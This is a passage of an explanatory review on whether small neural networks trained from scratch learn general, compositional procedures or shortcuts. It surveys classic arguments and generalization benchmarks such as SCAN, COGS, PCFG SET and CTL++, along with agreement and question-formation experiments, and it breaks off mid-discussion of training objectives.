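# Whether small neural networks trained from scratch on language learn compositional, content-independent subroutines

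## What the question asks and why small networks are used to study it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs match a set of examples. A high score after training does not show what the network has learned, and since the 1980s researchers have argued about whether networks trained on language learn general procedures or only patterns tied to their examples. Much of the evidence comes from small networks *trained from scratch*, which start from random weights and have no earlier training on other data.

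Suppose a toy language has ten colour words and one command, "swap". A network reads "swap red blue" and must write "blue red". After training, it gets every example right. It may have learned to find and write the second word, then the first, whatever the two words are. Or it may have memorized the answers, since ten words make only ninety ordered pairs of different words, and even a modest network can store that many.

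Finding the second word is one step of this task, and the same step could be used for another command, such as "last", whose answer is only the second word. A *subroutine* is a part of a network's computation that performs one step of a task and can be used in more than one larger task. A *compositional solution* breaks a task into subroutines and combines their results. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) contrasts this with matching each new input to a stored template. A subroutine is *content-independent* if it works the same way whichever words it is applied to. A network can have one property without the other. For example, it might have a separate step for finding the second word that works only for colours that appeared second in its training data.

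A *surface regularity* is a pattern in the training data that makes it possible to answer correctly there without using the general rule. For example, if "blue" always comes second when it appears in training, the strategy "if there is a blue, write it first" is always right in training but wrong on "swap blue red". A strategy that relies on such a pattern, and fails where the pattern no longer holds, is a *shortcut*.

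### Four ways to get the answer right

A network could score perfectly on "swap" in several ways. It could store templates, which are whole inputs saved with their answers. It could also use statistical shortcuts like the one about "blue", perhaps several combined.

It could also have learned a separate rule for each word in the vocabulary, such as one for "red" in second place and another for "blue" in second place. This is harder to spot, because such a network can handle pairs that were not in its training data. But nothing it learned about "red" carries over to a word for which it has no rule. The classic example is in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of the psychologist Gary Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2003). Marcus trained a network with four input units, three hidden units and four output units to copy strings of four binary digits, using only strings that ended in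 0. When he then gave it 1111, it generally produced 1110.

The cause is back-propagation, the standard training method. It changes the weight on a connection from an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity, so the weight never changes if the unit is always at zero. The weights feeding an output unit depend on that unit's error and not on any other unit's. The network was in effect learning four separate tasks, one per column, and the task for the last column was to output 0.

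The remaining possibility is one general procedure that writes whatever is second, then whatever is first. Marcus calls this an operation over variables. It works the same way whether or not the item in the slot is familiar. A lookup table does not qualify, however long it is. He also points out that the way the input is coded can determine, before training begins, whether a network will learn such an operation. A network that codes a number as the activity level of a single unit will copy any number once its one weight reaches 1.0. It has no way to treat some numbers differently from others.

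### Where the dispute comes from

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the view that networks of simple linked units can explain the mind without rules that operate on symbols. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity and explained it by saying that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements. A person who had learned English from a phrase book could know only one of the sentences, and a network with unrelated units for John as lover and John as loved could likewise process only one. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, though they allowed that a network might be the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

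That concession still complicates the argument. If someone finds a general procedure in a trained network, a connectionist can claim that networks learn such things, and a classicist (someone on Fodor and Pylyshyn's side) can reply that the network merely implements a symbol system. Marcus roughly agrees with the classicist about any network that really computes "copy". Whether a small network learns the procedure at all is a narrower question, and researchers can test it without settling which side the result supports.

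Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered the charge that networks cannot represent structure, and argued for a position between the two camps. He represents a structure by its *roles* (the places in it) and its *fillers* (the items that occupy them), each of them a vector, which is a list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in one vector by every number in the other, an operation written ⊗. Then add up the results for the whole structure:

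S = red ⊗ first + blue ⊗ second

If the role vectors are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying S by the vector for "second" returns the vector for "blue" exactly. The same multiplication would return "pink" or "green" if either filled that role instead, so the operation is content-independent. But Smolensky designed the scheme by hand, and he doubted that the learning rules of 1990 could find adequate representations of language on their own.

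Marcus's objection concerns that gap. He grants that a network with the right weights can represent a general rule, but denies that back-propagation will find those weights when the examples cover only part of the range. He compares the network with seven-month-old infants, who listened for two minutes to syllable strings of one pattern, such as "ga na ga", and then told that pattern apart from another in strings made entirely of new syllables. He does not call the network's behaviour an error. A final 1 never occurred in its training data, so 1110 is a sound inference, though people draw a different one.

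### The parts of a network

Most networks in this literature belong to one of two families. Both begin by looking up a vector, called an *embedding*, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them along with the network's other parameters.

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a single vector, the *recurrent state*, at each step. In the basic design, this state holds all the information about "red" that the network can still use when it reaches "blue".

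A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a vector for every position in the text. These vectors form the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It scores the other positions for relevance (only the earlier ones in most language models) and adds a transformed mix of their contents to the stream at its own position. A *feed-forward layer* works on each position separately. At the end, the network scores each word by comparing the final vector with that word's output vector, called its unembedding. A general solution to "swap" might need little more than a head that finds the second colour and copies it to the position where the answer begins.

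### Three grades of novelty

Telling the four solutions apart by behaviour requires test items that differ from the training items in a known way. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, set out a scale of such differences, and three of its levels matter most here.

The mildest test is a new combination of known words. For example, "red" has appeared first and "pink" has appeared second in training, but never in the same command. A network that has memorized whole pairs fails on "swap red pink", but one with a separate rule for each word passes, so passing doesn't show that a network has learned a single rule that works for any word. *Connectionism and Systematicity* (Phillips, 1994) reports an analysis by the philosopher Robert Hadley of the training sets for several well-known recurrent networks. Every word had probably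 appeared in every position, so those networks had passed only this mild test.

A harder test puts a known word in a position where it never appeared in training. In Phillips's example, a network trained on sentences with "Mary" only as the subject is tested on sentences with "Mary" as the object. *COGS* (2020), a widely used test of sentence interpretation, includes pairings of word and grammatical role that never occur in training. A network that learned a separate rule for each word in each position would fail on these pairings. Marcus ran a version of this test with his digits. An extra input unit told the network whether to copy a string or invert it. He trained the network to invert all sixteen strings, but to copy only those ending in 0. Although the network had been trained on many inputs ending in 1, it still could not copy 1111.

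The last case is a word the network has never seen. Niklasson and van Gelder expected this to be harder than a known word in a new place, and found that it was in their experiments. But *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) tested sentence embeddings and found poorer generalization to words seen only in a different context than to words never seen at all. One plausible reason is that seeing a word in only one context gives the network evidence that the word belongs there, which it doesn't have for a new word.

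Failure on an unseen word is also the hardest result to interpret, because the network never trained that word's embedding. Marcus showed that back-propagation does not change the connections from an inactive input unit, and the same is true of the embedding of an absent word. *CANINE* (2021) observes that even rare words keep embeddings close to their random starting values. A network may have a general "find the second word" step and still fail, because the embedding it finds is unlike any vector its later layers have processed. Niklasson and van Gelder compare this to asking a person to use the word "zork" correctly without saying whether it is a noun or a verb.

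To fix this, they trained the network on 126 logical inferences that never used the symbol *s*, then had a second network produce a vector for *s* that marked it as a proposition, like *p* and *q*. The trained network got all 162 inferences with *s* right, from each of five random starts. It is debatable how much of this success is due to the network. Phillips raises a problem with the output code in his own earlier work. If the code already makes the words resemble one another in useful ways, success may reflect that resemblance and say little about any grasp of sentence structure. The vector for *s* seems open to the same objection.

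Training also causes problems at the output. Each training step lowers the scores of words that are not the answer, so the score of a word that is never the answer keeps falling. *To See the Unseen* (2026) finds that transformers learn not to emit unseen tokens, and that the unembeddings of those tokens collapse until they are nearly alike. When the researchers froze the embeddings at their random starting values, all their models generalized to unseen tokens. Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps also worked if the training data were varied enough or the network had attention heads built for copying. So at least some failures on new words come from the network's input and output vectors, and the procedure between them may be sound.

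The middle of the network can also be at fault. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that, early in training, a simplified transformer with large embeddings trained on a copying task does not reduce its error on symbols absent from the training data. Each attention head multiplies the vector it reads by a learned matrix, which is fitted to the vectors seen in training. Adding a multiple *b* of the identity matrix to this learned matrix makes the head also pass on *b* times the vector itself, whatever the vector is. This change adds only one number per head and lets the network copy symbols absent from the training data.

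### Why behaviour is not enough

Even a well-designed test can mislead researchers about a system's internal structure. Lepori and colleagues give the example of a probabilistic model that is compositional by construction, representing colour and shape separately and then combining them. If the model also assigns a low prior probability to blue and a high one to red, it may answer "red circle" when shown a blue circle. It would then fail a test for compositional structure despite having that structure.

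A good score without a compositional solution is easier to produce than a poor score with one. If the test items for "swap" come from the same ninety pairs as the training items, a lookup table with ninety entries scores 100 per cent. Fodor and Pylyshyn listed storing every pair among the "inappropriate tricks" that a theory of mind should rule out. A poor score therefore does not prove that a network lacks a compositional solution, and a good score proves that it has one only as far as the test rules out the alternatives.

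For this reason, many researchers intervene on the network itself. *Ablation* removes a component, or replaces its output with a neutral value, to see what the network can no longer do. If one part of the network has the sole function of finding the second word, removing it should make the network fail at "swap" and "last" but not at a command that needs only the first word. Lepori and colleagues searched trained networks for parts whose removal has this kind of selective effect.

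*Activation patching* replaces an internal value with the one the network computes on a different input. For example, an experimenter runs the network on "swap red green" and records the output of one attention head, then inserts that output while the network runs on "swap red blue". If the answer changes from "blue red" to "green red", that head carries the identity of the second word. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) uses this method to follow a value through a transformer as it computes what a variable stands for. A single successful patch shows where the information travels, but to show that the step is content-independent, the experimenter has to repeat the patch with many words, including words held out of training.

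### What small networks can and cannot show

The networks called small range from Marcus's copying network, which has eleven units, to the transformer that Wu and colleagues trained, which has 37.8 million weights. For all of them, the researcher generated or collected all of the training data, and so can check that the network has never seen a given test item.

Researchers usually cannot be sure that the words in a test are new to a pretrained model, one that has already learned from a vast body of text. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that when researchers replaced words in compositionality tests with random strings of letters, the accuracy of pretrained models dropped drastically, while that of models without pretraining did not. This suggests that the pretrained models had benefited from having seen the supposedly new words before, though the oddness of the strings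 may account for some of the drop.

Small networks also take little compute to retrain from different random starting weights, and a researcher can save copies during training to see when a mechanism appears. And they are small enough to search thoroughly. The transformer that Wu and colleagues studied has 12 layers with 8 attention heads each, so there are 96 heads to patch.

None of this justifies direct conclusions about large models. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) used *COGS* and SCAN, a test in which a network turns simple commands into sequences of actions, to compare pretrained models with models trained from scratch. The pretrained models generalized better, even when the pretraining text contained no English or consisted of computer code. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made generalization worse, so the kind of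 pretraining data matters. When a model trained from scratch fails, the cause may therefore be the relatively small set of artificial training sentences more than the transformer itself.

Larger models can also rely less on shortcuts. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) studied pretrained models that judge how two sentences are related by counting the words they share. Larger models and models trained longer on the task relied on this much less, but the difference did not show up in standard validation scores.

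## Generalization tests on artificial command languages

To test whether a network has learned a general rule or a shortcut, many researchers invent a small language. They write a grammar that generates every legal command and a set of rules that determines the correct output for each. They then leave some combinations out of training and test the network on them. An output with one wrong symbol usually counts as wrong.

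Most of these tests produce two scores, one for new items drawn in the same way as the training items and one for the withheld combinations. A large gap between them suggests that the network has learned something narrower than the rules of the language. The scores below are for networks from 2017 to 2022.

### Composing lookup tables

*Memorize or generalize?* (Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, 2018) uses the simplest of these languages, which consists only of lookup tables for the eight possible strings of three binary digits. Each table pairs every string with a randomly chosen output string, and no two strings share an output. A network can only memorize the tables, but it could learn a general way of chaining them together. Suppose table *g* turns 001 into 110, and table *c* turns 110 into 111. The command "gc:001" means "apply *g* to 001, then apply *c* to the result". The correct output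 is 110111, the intermediate result followed by the final one.

The researchers made eight tables and all 64 ordered pairs of them. For each pair, they withheld two of the eight inputs from training, which gave 128 test items. A network that had memorized the pairs as 64 separate tables would have no entry for these inputs, while one that applied the first table and then the second could compute the correct outputs.

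They first checked that a small recurrent network could do this. They designed a code for the recurrent state, in which some units represented the current table, some the next table and some the input string, and trained the state directly to match this code. The network then learned the tables from single-table examples only and answered 96 per cent of all single and composed items correctly.

Next they removed this guidance and trained 50,000 networks on examples alone. Each was a small LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent design with gates that control what the state keeps. The networks averaged 19.6 per cent on the withheld inputs, compared with 4.6 per cent for control networks, for which the two-letter codes had no consistent relation to the tables. About 2 per cent of the networks scored above 80 per cent, and 0.75 per cent scored above 90 per cent. The starting weights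 did not seem to matter. The researchers retrained 1,000 times each from one of the best starting points and one of the worst, and the two groups succeeded about equally often. They concluded that the random order of the training examples made the difference.

Even the successful networks were only partly compositional. In one follow-up, the researchers scrambled the names of the pairs, so that "db" might always stand for tables *a* and *h*. The spread of scores hardly changed, so the networks had probably memorized which tables each code stood for rather than interpreting "gc" as "*g*, then *c*". When the researchers withheld whole pairs, so that a network had to use the individual letters to identify the tables, the networks did not generalize well.

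They also trained networks on pairs without any single tables, and the share of networks above 90 per cent rose to 5.55 per cent. This suggests that the networks built their own versions of the tables while learning the pairs, and made little use of what they had learned about each table on its own. A successful network presumably reuses one lookup step in several pairs, which makes that step a subroutine, but the letter that names the table does not reliably trigger it.

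### Functions that never meet in training

*CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) made combinations withheld from training its main test. It defines 32 random functions on eight symbols, splits them into two groups, and chains up to six functions in one command. In version R of the task, each training command uses functions from a single group, and the test commands alternate between groups. Version A swaps these patterns between training and test. Training in both versions includes every function applied alone to every symbol, so the test commands differ only in which functions stand next to each other.

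The researchers compared three small networks, each with fewer than 700,000 weights: a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the command in both directions; a transformer; and the Neural Data Router, a transformer that the same researchers had modified to encourage compositional solutions. All three were essentially perfect on familiar material. On the withheld combinations, the LSTM averaged 100 per cent in version R and 95 per cent in version A. The transformer averaged 75 and 21 per cent, and the Neural Data Router 75 and 34 per cent. Random guessing would give 12.5 per cent.

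The Neural Data Router had earlier scored perfectly on chains of functions longer than those in training, so success with longer chains does not guarantee success with new neighbours. The averages also hide large differences between runs, as in the search by Liška and colleagues. In version R, 32 per cent of the Neural Data Router's runs and 20 per cent of the transformer's scored above 95 per cent, but no run of either model did so in version A.

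Because the language is so small, the researchers could look for the cause. For each function, they fed in the symbol that should produce a 6 and recorded the network's vector just before the final output. In successful runs, the vectors for a given symbol were similar regardless of which function had produced it. In one failed run of version R, the vectors for 6 fell into two clusters, one for each group of functions. During training, a function in the first group had only received a 6 in its own group's form, so it could not process a 6 that a function from the second group passed on in the other form.

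Every function in that failed network worked on its own, but the network lacked a shared format for passing results from one function to another. Functions that had to work with both groups could supply one, so Csordás and colleagues built a third version in which some functions followed both groups during training. The Neural Data Router reached 100 per cent only when 16 of the 32 functions did so and the two groups shared six of the eight symbols for each of those functions. They consider that much overlap unrealistic in natural language.

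### Known words in new commands

SCAN is closer to language. Lake and Baroni (2017) built it from 13 English words and six actions in *Generalization without Systematicity*. For example, the command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, where LTURN is a left turn. The grammar generates 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni tested 180 configurations of recurrent networks, five times each, and the best overall was an LSTM with two layers of 200 units.

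This network got 99.7 per cent of commands right when tested on a random fifth that had been withheld from training. It still got about 93 per cent right after training on only 4 per cent of all commands. But most of these test commands were only mildly new. Even with 2 per cent of the commands in training, every test command without "and" or "after" had also occurred in training, eight times on average. For the longer commands, the network mainly had to join two halves that had already occurred in training.

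The result changed when Lake and Baroni withheld a word's combinations from training. "Jump" appeared only by itself, in a tenth of all training presentations, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of command. When tested on commands such as "jump twice", the network got 0.08 per cent right, and the best configuration got 1.2 per cent. In Niklasson and van Gelder's terms, "jump" was a known word in a new position, so an untrained embedding cannot explain the failure.

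The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90 per cent accuracy. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the outputs seen in training. The command "walk left" also produces LTURN, so the network had learned to produce that action within longer sequences, whereas JUMP occurred only as the whole output for "jump". They also compared the network's final states after different commands. The states for "run" and "look" were similar, with a cosine of 0.73 (1 would mean the same direction). The state for "jump" had a cosine of 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

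Seeing "jump" only on its own may give the network too little evidence that the word behaves like "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some composed "jump" commands to the training data. With eight of them, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3 per cent. It rose to 77.8 per cent with 16 and to 88.4 per cent with 32. So the network can learn to use "jump" in new combinations, but it improves gradually, whereas a learner that treated verbs as interchangeable values of a variable should need fewer examples.

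SCAN also has a length test. Lake and Baroni trained the networks on commands that require at most 22 actions and tested them on commands that require 24 to 48. The best overall network scored 13.8 per cent. To check whether it was ending its output too early, they forced it to continue to the correct length, which raised the score only to 23.6 per cent. But the same change raised the score of the configuration that did best on this test from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent, so a good part of that network's failure came from ending its output too early.

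### Nested operations on strings

SCAN commands are at most nine words long and have very little nesting. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) introduced PCFG SET, in which the commands are string operations that can be nested to any depth. In the input "append swap F G H , repeat I J", "swap" exchanges the first and last letters of F G H to give H G F, "repeat" turns I J into I J I J, and "append" joins the results to give H G F I J I J. PCFG SET has ten operations and 520 letter-like symbols, and its commands are matched in length and depth to English sentences from a translation corpus.

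They trained an LSTM, a convolutional network (which combines neighbouring words in small windows, layer by layer) and a transformer with six encoder layers and six decoder layers. For one test, they removed every training command that contained any of four pairs of adjacent operations, such as "swap repeat". The operations in each pair still appeared in other commands. For another, they trained on commands with up to eight operations and tested on those with nine or more. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct outputs, averaged over three runs.

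| Test items | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar material | 79 | 85 | 92 |
| Withheld pairs of operations | 53 | 56 | 72 |
| More operations than in training | 30 | 31 | 50 |

All three networks made no errors on single-operation commands, so the errors they did make came from combining operations. The gap between the first two rows surprised Hupkes and colleagues, because they had designed the data so that even familiar items would require recombination. One explanation they offer is that removing the four pairs left slightly fewer examples of the operations involved. Later researchers have used PCFG SET to look for circuits, since each operation is an obvious candidate for a subroutine.

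### From sentences to logical forms

Kim and Linzen built *COGS* to bring such tests closer to English. The network reads a sentence and writes a formula for its meaning. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula is:

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2,x1) AND eat.theme(x2,x4)`

The number after each *x* is the position of the corresponding word, counting from zero. So *x2* is the eating, *x1* is the thing that eats and *x4* is the thing eaten.

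The training set has 24,155 examples and leaves 21 kinds of gap, each tested with 1,000 sentences. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a known word has to fill a new place in a known structure. For example, "hedgehog" is a subject in training and an object in the test. The other three are structural, meaning that the structure itself is new. In one, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" are only objects in training, and the network has to interpret them as subjects in the test. The other two involve nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced". Training includes nesting to a depth of two, and the test covers depths of three to twelve.

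Kim and Linzen trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights and two LSTMs of similar size. All scored between 96 and 99 per cent on familiar material. On the withheld material, the transformer averaged 35 per cent, the ordinary LSTM 32 per cent and the bidirectional LSTM 16 per cent. Scores varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. A transformer with five times as many weights did no better. Giving the networks 100 examples of each critical word instead of one helped, but it could do so only in the lexical cases.

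Almost all the successes were lexical. In one lexical case, the transformer was trained on a verb such as "blessed" only in the active voice and then had to interpret it in the passive, and every run scored close to 100 per cent. On the structural cases, all three networks scored at or near zero. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates. A network can do this without being able to build a new template out of old ones, as the structural cases require.

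### Replies and later corrections

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), which Baroni co-wrote, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested recurrent networks on combinations withheld from training, such as "jump around right", whose words were all well practised in other commands. The networks generalized considerably, but according to Hupkes and colleagues, the paper maintained the earlier conclusion that such networks do not learn compositionally.

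*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) made a more damaging reply, about how researchers had trained the transformers. It kept the tasks but changed basic settings, which raised the transformers' scores from 35 to 81 per cent on *COGS* and from 50 to 85 per cent on the PCFG SET test with more operations than in training. On a SCAN length test with the cutoff at 26 actions, they reached 100 per cent.

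One change was to how the model encodes word order. A standard transformer adds a vector for each absolute position, and the vectors for positions beyond the longest training example get no training. Relative encodings instead represent the distance between two words. According to Csordás and colleagues, they largely solve the problem of deciding when to end an output in SCAN. Another change was to use the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. An operation learned for one step is then available at the next, whereas an ordinary transformer may have to learn it again in each layer.

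They also changed when training stops. Kim and Linzen had stopped training once the score no longer improved on validation items, which came from the same source as the training set. In the 2021 experiments, transformers that did better and worse on the withheld combinations typically had the same scores on such items. A researcher who uses these scores to choose settings or decide when to stop therefore gets almost no information about performance on the withheld combinations.

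These results show that transformers can do better than the early scores, but not that the improved networks had learned general procedures. Eighteen of the 21 kinds of gap in *COGS* are lexical, so a network that solved all of those and none of the structural ones would score 86 per cent. A total of 81 per cent is therefore compatible with complete failure on new structures. The settings are also not enough for every test, since the transformer that did badly on *CTL++* a year later already had relative encodings and shared layers.

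*ReCOGS* (2023) makes a different objection. Kim and Linzen wanted to test whether a network works out meanings, but they scored whether it wrote a formula in one particular notation. *ReCOGS* identifies three incidental details of that notation which strongly affect the scores, and concludes that they cast doubt on the test's validity. Notation could matter because the formulas identify words by position, counting from 0. The verb is word 2 in "The cake burned" but word 5 in "The cake on the table burned", so a network has to write different numbers for the same relation between the cake and the burning.

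Kim and Linzen had anticipated part of this issue. They found that only 0.5 per cent of the errors on deeper nesting had the right structure with the wrong numbers, while in 90.3 per cent the network had stopped too early. Numbering alone was therefore not the main problem, at least for nesting, although relative encodings did reduce this kind of failure in SCAN.

Results from one invented language may not apply to others. In *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022) sampled 2,800 languages at random. Each came from a finite-state transducer, a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time. The machine's current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes and which state comes next. Each combination of state and symbol is called a transition. They collected at least 20,000 input-output pairs from each machine, withheld a random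 fifth and trained an LSTM on the rest.

The LSTM tended to learn a language either completely or hardly at all. It usually succeeded when every transition occurred in at least about 400 training examples, and a larger LSTM needed fewer. The researchers drew each transition at random, so a network can't predict one from another and has to learn each separately. Needing many examples of each transition is therefore not evidence that the LSTM failed to learn a general rule. The general part of the task is carrying the state forward correctly through new sequences, and the LSTM did that well once it had learned the transitions.

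SCAN was an exception to this pattern. Written as a transducer, it needs 7,728 states, while the largest random machines had 100. By the standard of 400 examples per transition, 20,000 pairs should have been much too few, yet the LSTM learned SCAN almost perfectly. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that this is because a very small grammar of nested phrases generates all of SCAN. If so, the network used regularities that the transducer does not express, such as "twice" having the same effect after any verb. But the test items were a random sample, as in Lake and Baroni's first experiment, where accuracy was 99.7 per cent, so this success does not conflict with the failure on "jump".

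### Inferring a procedure from a score

A failure on withheld combinations does not show which part of the intended procedure is missing. The failed *CTL++* network's functions each worked on their own, but its score alone would not distinguish it from a network with no subroutines.

A high score is no clearer evidence of what a network has learned. In the "turn left" experiment, Lake and Baroni examined a typical run of the network that scored 90 per cent. All 45 of its errors were commands joined by "and" or "after" in which one part was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". For example, it interpreted "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left". This pattern would be very strange if the network had one step that interpreted "turn left" and another that joined two commands. Lake and Baroni conclude that even where the network had apparently learned to compose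 almost perfectly, it had done so in a counter-intuitive way.

Hupkes and colleagues suggest how a network could do well on PCFG SET without learning a separate procedure for each operation. If "repeat copy" is common in training, the network might learn it as a single unit. It would then process a long command as a chain of such units. This would work when every pair of operations in the command is common in training, but break down on pairs that never occurred there. The transformer's drop from 92 to 72 per cent fits this account but does not prove it.

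They also devised tests that compare a network's answers with each other instead of with the correct answer. In one, they gave each of four operations a second name, which appeared in training only in commands with a single operation. They then replaced the old name with the new one in longer commands. The transformer gave the same output for both versions 90 per cent of the time. But it could have done so by learning to use each name correctly, without a shared procedure for the two. If both names led to the same procedure, its wrong answers should match too. Among the pairs in which at least one answer was wrong, only 34 per cent matched.

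In another test, the researchers made the network solve each command one operation at a time. For "echo append C , prepend B , A", it first had to answer "prepend B , A", which gives A B. They put its answer back into the command, had it solve "append C , A B", and continued until no operations were left. A network that normally works from the innermost operation outwards should reach the same final answer when it receives the whole command at once. The transformer's two answers agreed only 54 per cent of the time, although it got 92 per cent of the whole commands right. Part of the mismatch may arise because the strings in the training commands had at most five symbols, while the intermediate results put back into a command could be longer.

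## Behaviour of networks trained on English text and English-like sentences

In English, unlike in invented command languages, the meaning of a sentence often provides clues to its grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", the verb is plural because its subject, "dogs", is plural. But a network could choose "bark" over "barks" without finding the subject, because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. Researchers have to remove such clues to test whether a network applies a grammatical rule regardless of the words involved.

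### Agreement in meaningless sentences

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, turned real sentences into nonsense by replacing each content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical features, such as singular or plural. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The grammar still requires "finds" rather than "find", but the meaning no longer helps to predict it. A network passes if it gives the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In every sentence, at least three words separate the two that must agree.

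The networks were LSTM language models, trained only to predict the next word. The training text for each of four languages was a 90-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the five networks that best predicted held-out text.

| Language | Original sentences | Nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 |
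| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 |

A network with a fully content-independent rule should do about equally well on both kinds of sentence, so the drops suggest that these networks relied partly on content. For comparison, a model that only counts sequences of up to five words fell from 63.4 to 43.4 per cent in English, which is below chance.

Italian speakers who took the same test also did worse on nonsense sentences, falling from 94.5 to 88.4 per cent, almost as large a drop as the network's. Some of the nonsense sentences have two readings. In an Italian phrase meaning "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", for example, the word order lets "pedestrian" describe either the orchard or the rules. Both the people and the network tended to choose the rules, which counted as wrong. A drop of six or seven points is therefore weak evidence against a general rule.

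The English average is harder to interpret because it comes from only 41 original sentences of two kinds. When a clause separated the subject from its verb, as in "the girl the boys like is", accuracy fell from 89.6 per cent on the original sentences to 68.7 per cent after random replacement. When the sentence joined two verbs, as in the shuttle example, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 82.5 per cent. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on the original sentences of this second kind to examples such as "if you have any questions or need", where "needs" also makes sense as a noun. Random replacement removed many of these ambiguities. The overall drop of seven points therefore combines a fall of 21 points with a rise of 15 points that has little to do with grammar.

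The fall of 21 points is the better evidence that the English networks depended on content. Accuracy on the same construction fell by a similar amount in Hebrew, but only from 93.3 to 92.5 per cent in Italian. Whether an LSTM learns a rule that works for any words may therefore depend on the language. Gulordava and colleagues suggest that networks are less likely to learn to track abstract structure from English, because it has few word endings and many words that belong to more than one part of speech.

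The nonsense sentences consist of ordinary words, most of which have presumably occurred in many positions in the training text. The test therefore involves only the mildest kind of novelty, new combinations of known words. A network has to learn whether each noun is singular or plural. The test measures whether the network can then carry that information to the verb regardless of which noun it came from. Later researchers found individual units in such a network that do this.

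### Two rules that fit the same training data

Correct agreement does not show which rule a network uses, since several rules may give the same answer. A more direct method is to train a network only on examples that fit both of two rules, then test it on sentences where the rules give different answers. The usual task is to turn a statement into a question. In training, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?"

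A *linear* rule, which depends only on word order, moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. A *hierarchical* rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, wherever it appears. Both rules move "does" here. With "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", however, the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions of this second type, yet all learn the hierarchical rule. He concluded that people have an inborn bias towards such rules. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) looked for network designs with the same bias. They used an artificial English of 75 words and added a second task, copying statements unchanged. During training, statements like the one about the walrus that doesn't sing appeared only in the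 copying task. They scored the first word of each question, because most networks made unrelated errors later in the sentence.

They trained 100 networks of each design. Eight of the nine basic recurrent designs learned the training task, and their median scores on the test questions ranged from 1 to 78 per cent. Two of them mostly followed the hierarchical rule, but a second task showed that they had no general bias towards it. That task was to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule gives "swims", which agrees with the zebra, and the linear rule gives "swim", which agrees with the nearest noun. No recurrent design that read sentences word by word scored above 5 per cent on this task.

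Only one design did well on both tasks, with 99 per cent on questions and 94 per cent on tense. It received the correct syntax tree for each sentence and combined the words in the order the tree specified. Its scores fell to 5 and 7 per cent when the trees had the wrong shape. An ordinary recurrent network that received the correct trees as brackets in the text scored 35 and 0 per cent. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalization may require a network with syntactic structure built in.

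The tree-based design also got 69 per cent of the test questions entirely right, while every other design was close to zero, including the two recurrent designs that usually chose the right first word. Those networks may have learned to find the main auxiliary, but they could not use that step to write a complete question of the new type.

Transformers did no better at first. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found that transformers had a strong bias toward linear rules, and attributed their success on other tests of syntax to the size of their training sets.

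### Training time, objective and data

Three later studies trained transformers from scratch that did follow the hierarchical rule, but each emphasized a different cause.

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers for much longer than earlier researchers, who had stopped when accuracy on familiar types of sentence no longer improved. At that point, the transformers averaged below 40 per cent on the test questions and below 50 per cent on tense. After 300,000 training steps, average accuracy reached about 80 per cent, and several runs were nearly perfect. Generalization that appears long after a network has fitted its training data is called *grokking*. Transformers of medium depth generalized most often. Murty and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to stopping too soon and to using too few or too many layers.

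Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, point to the training objective instead. The earlier transformers were trained only to predict the question, while those in the 2023 study were language models, trained to predict every word of both the original statement and the question. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on up to five tasks, with five runs each. Only language modelling gave high scores on all the tasks, averaging about 75 per cent on English questions.

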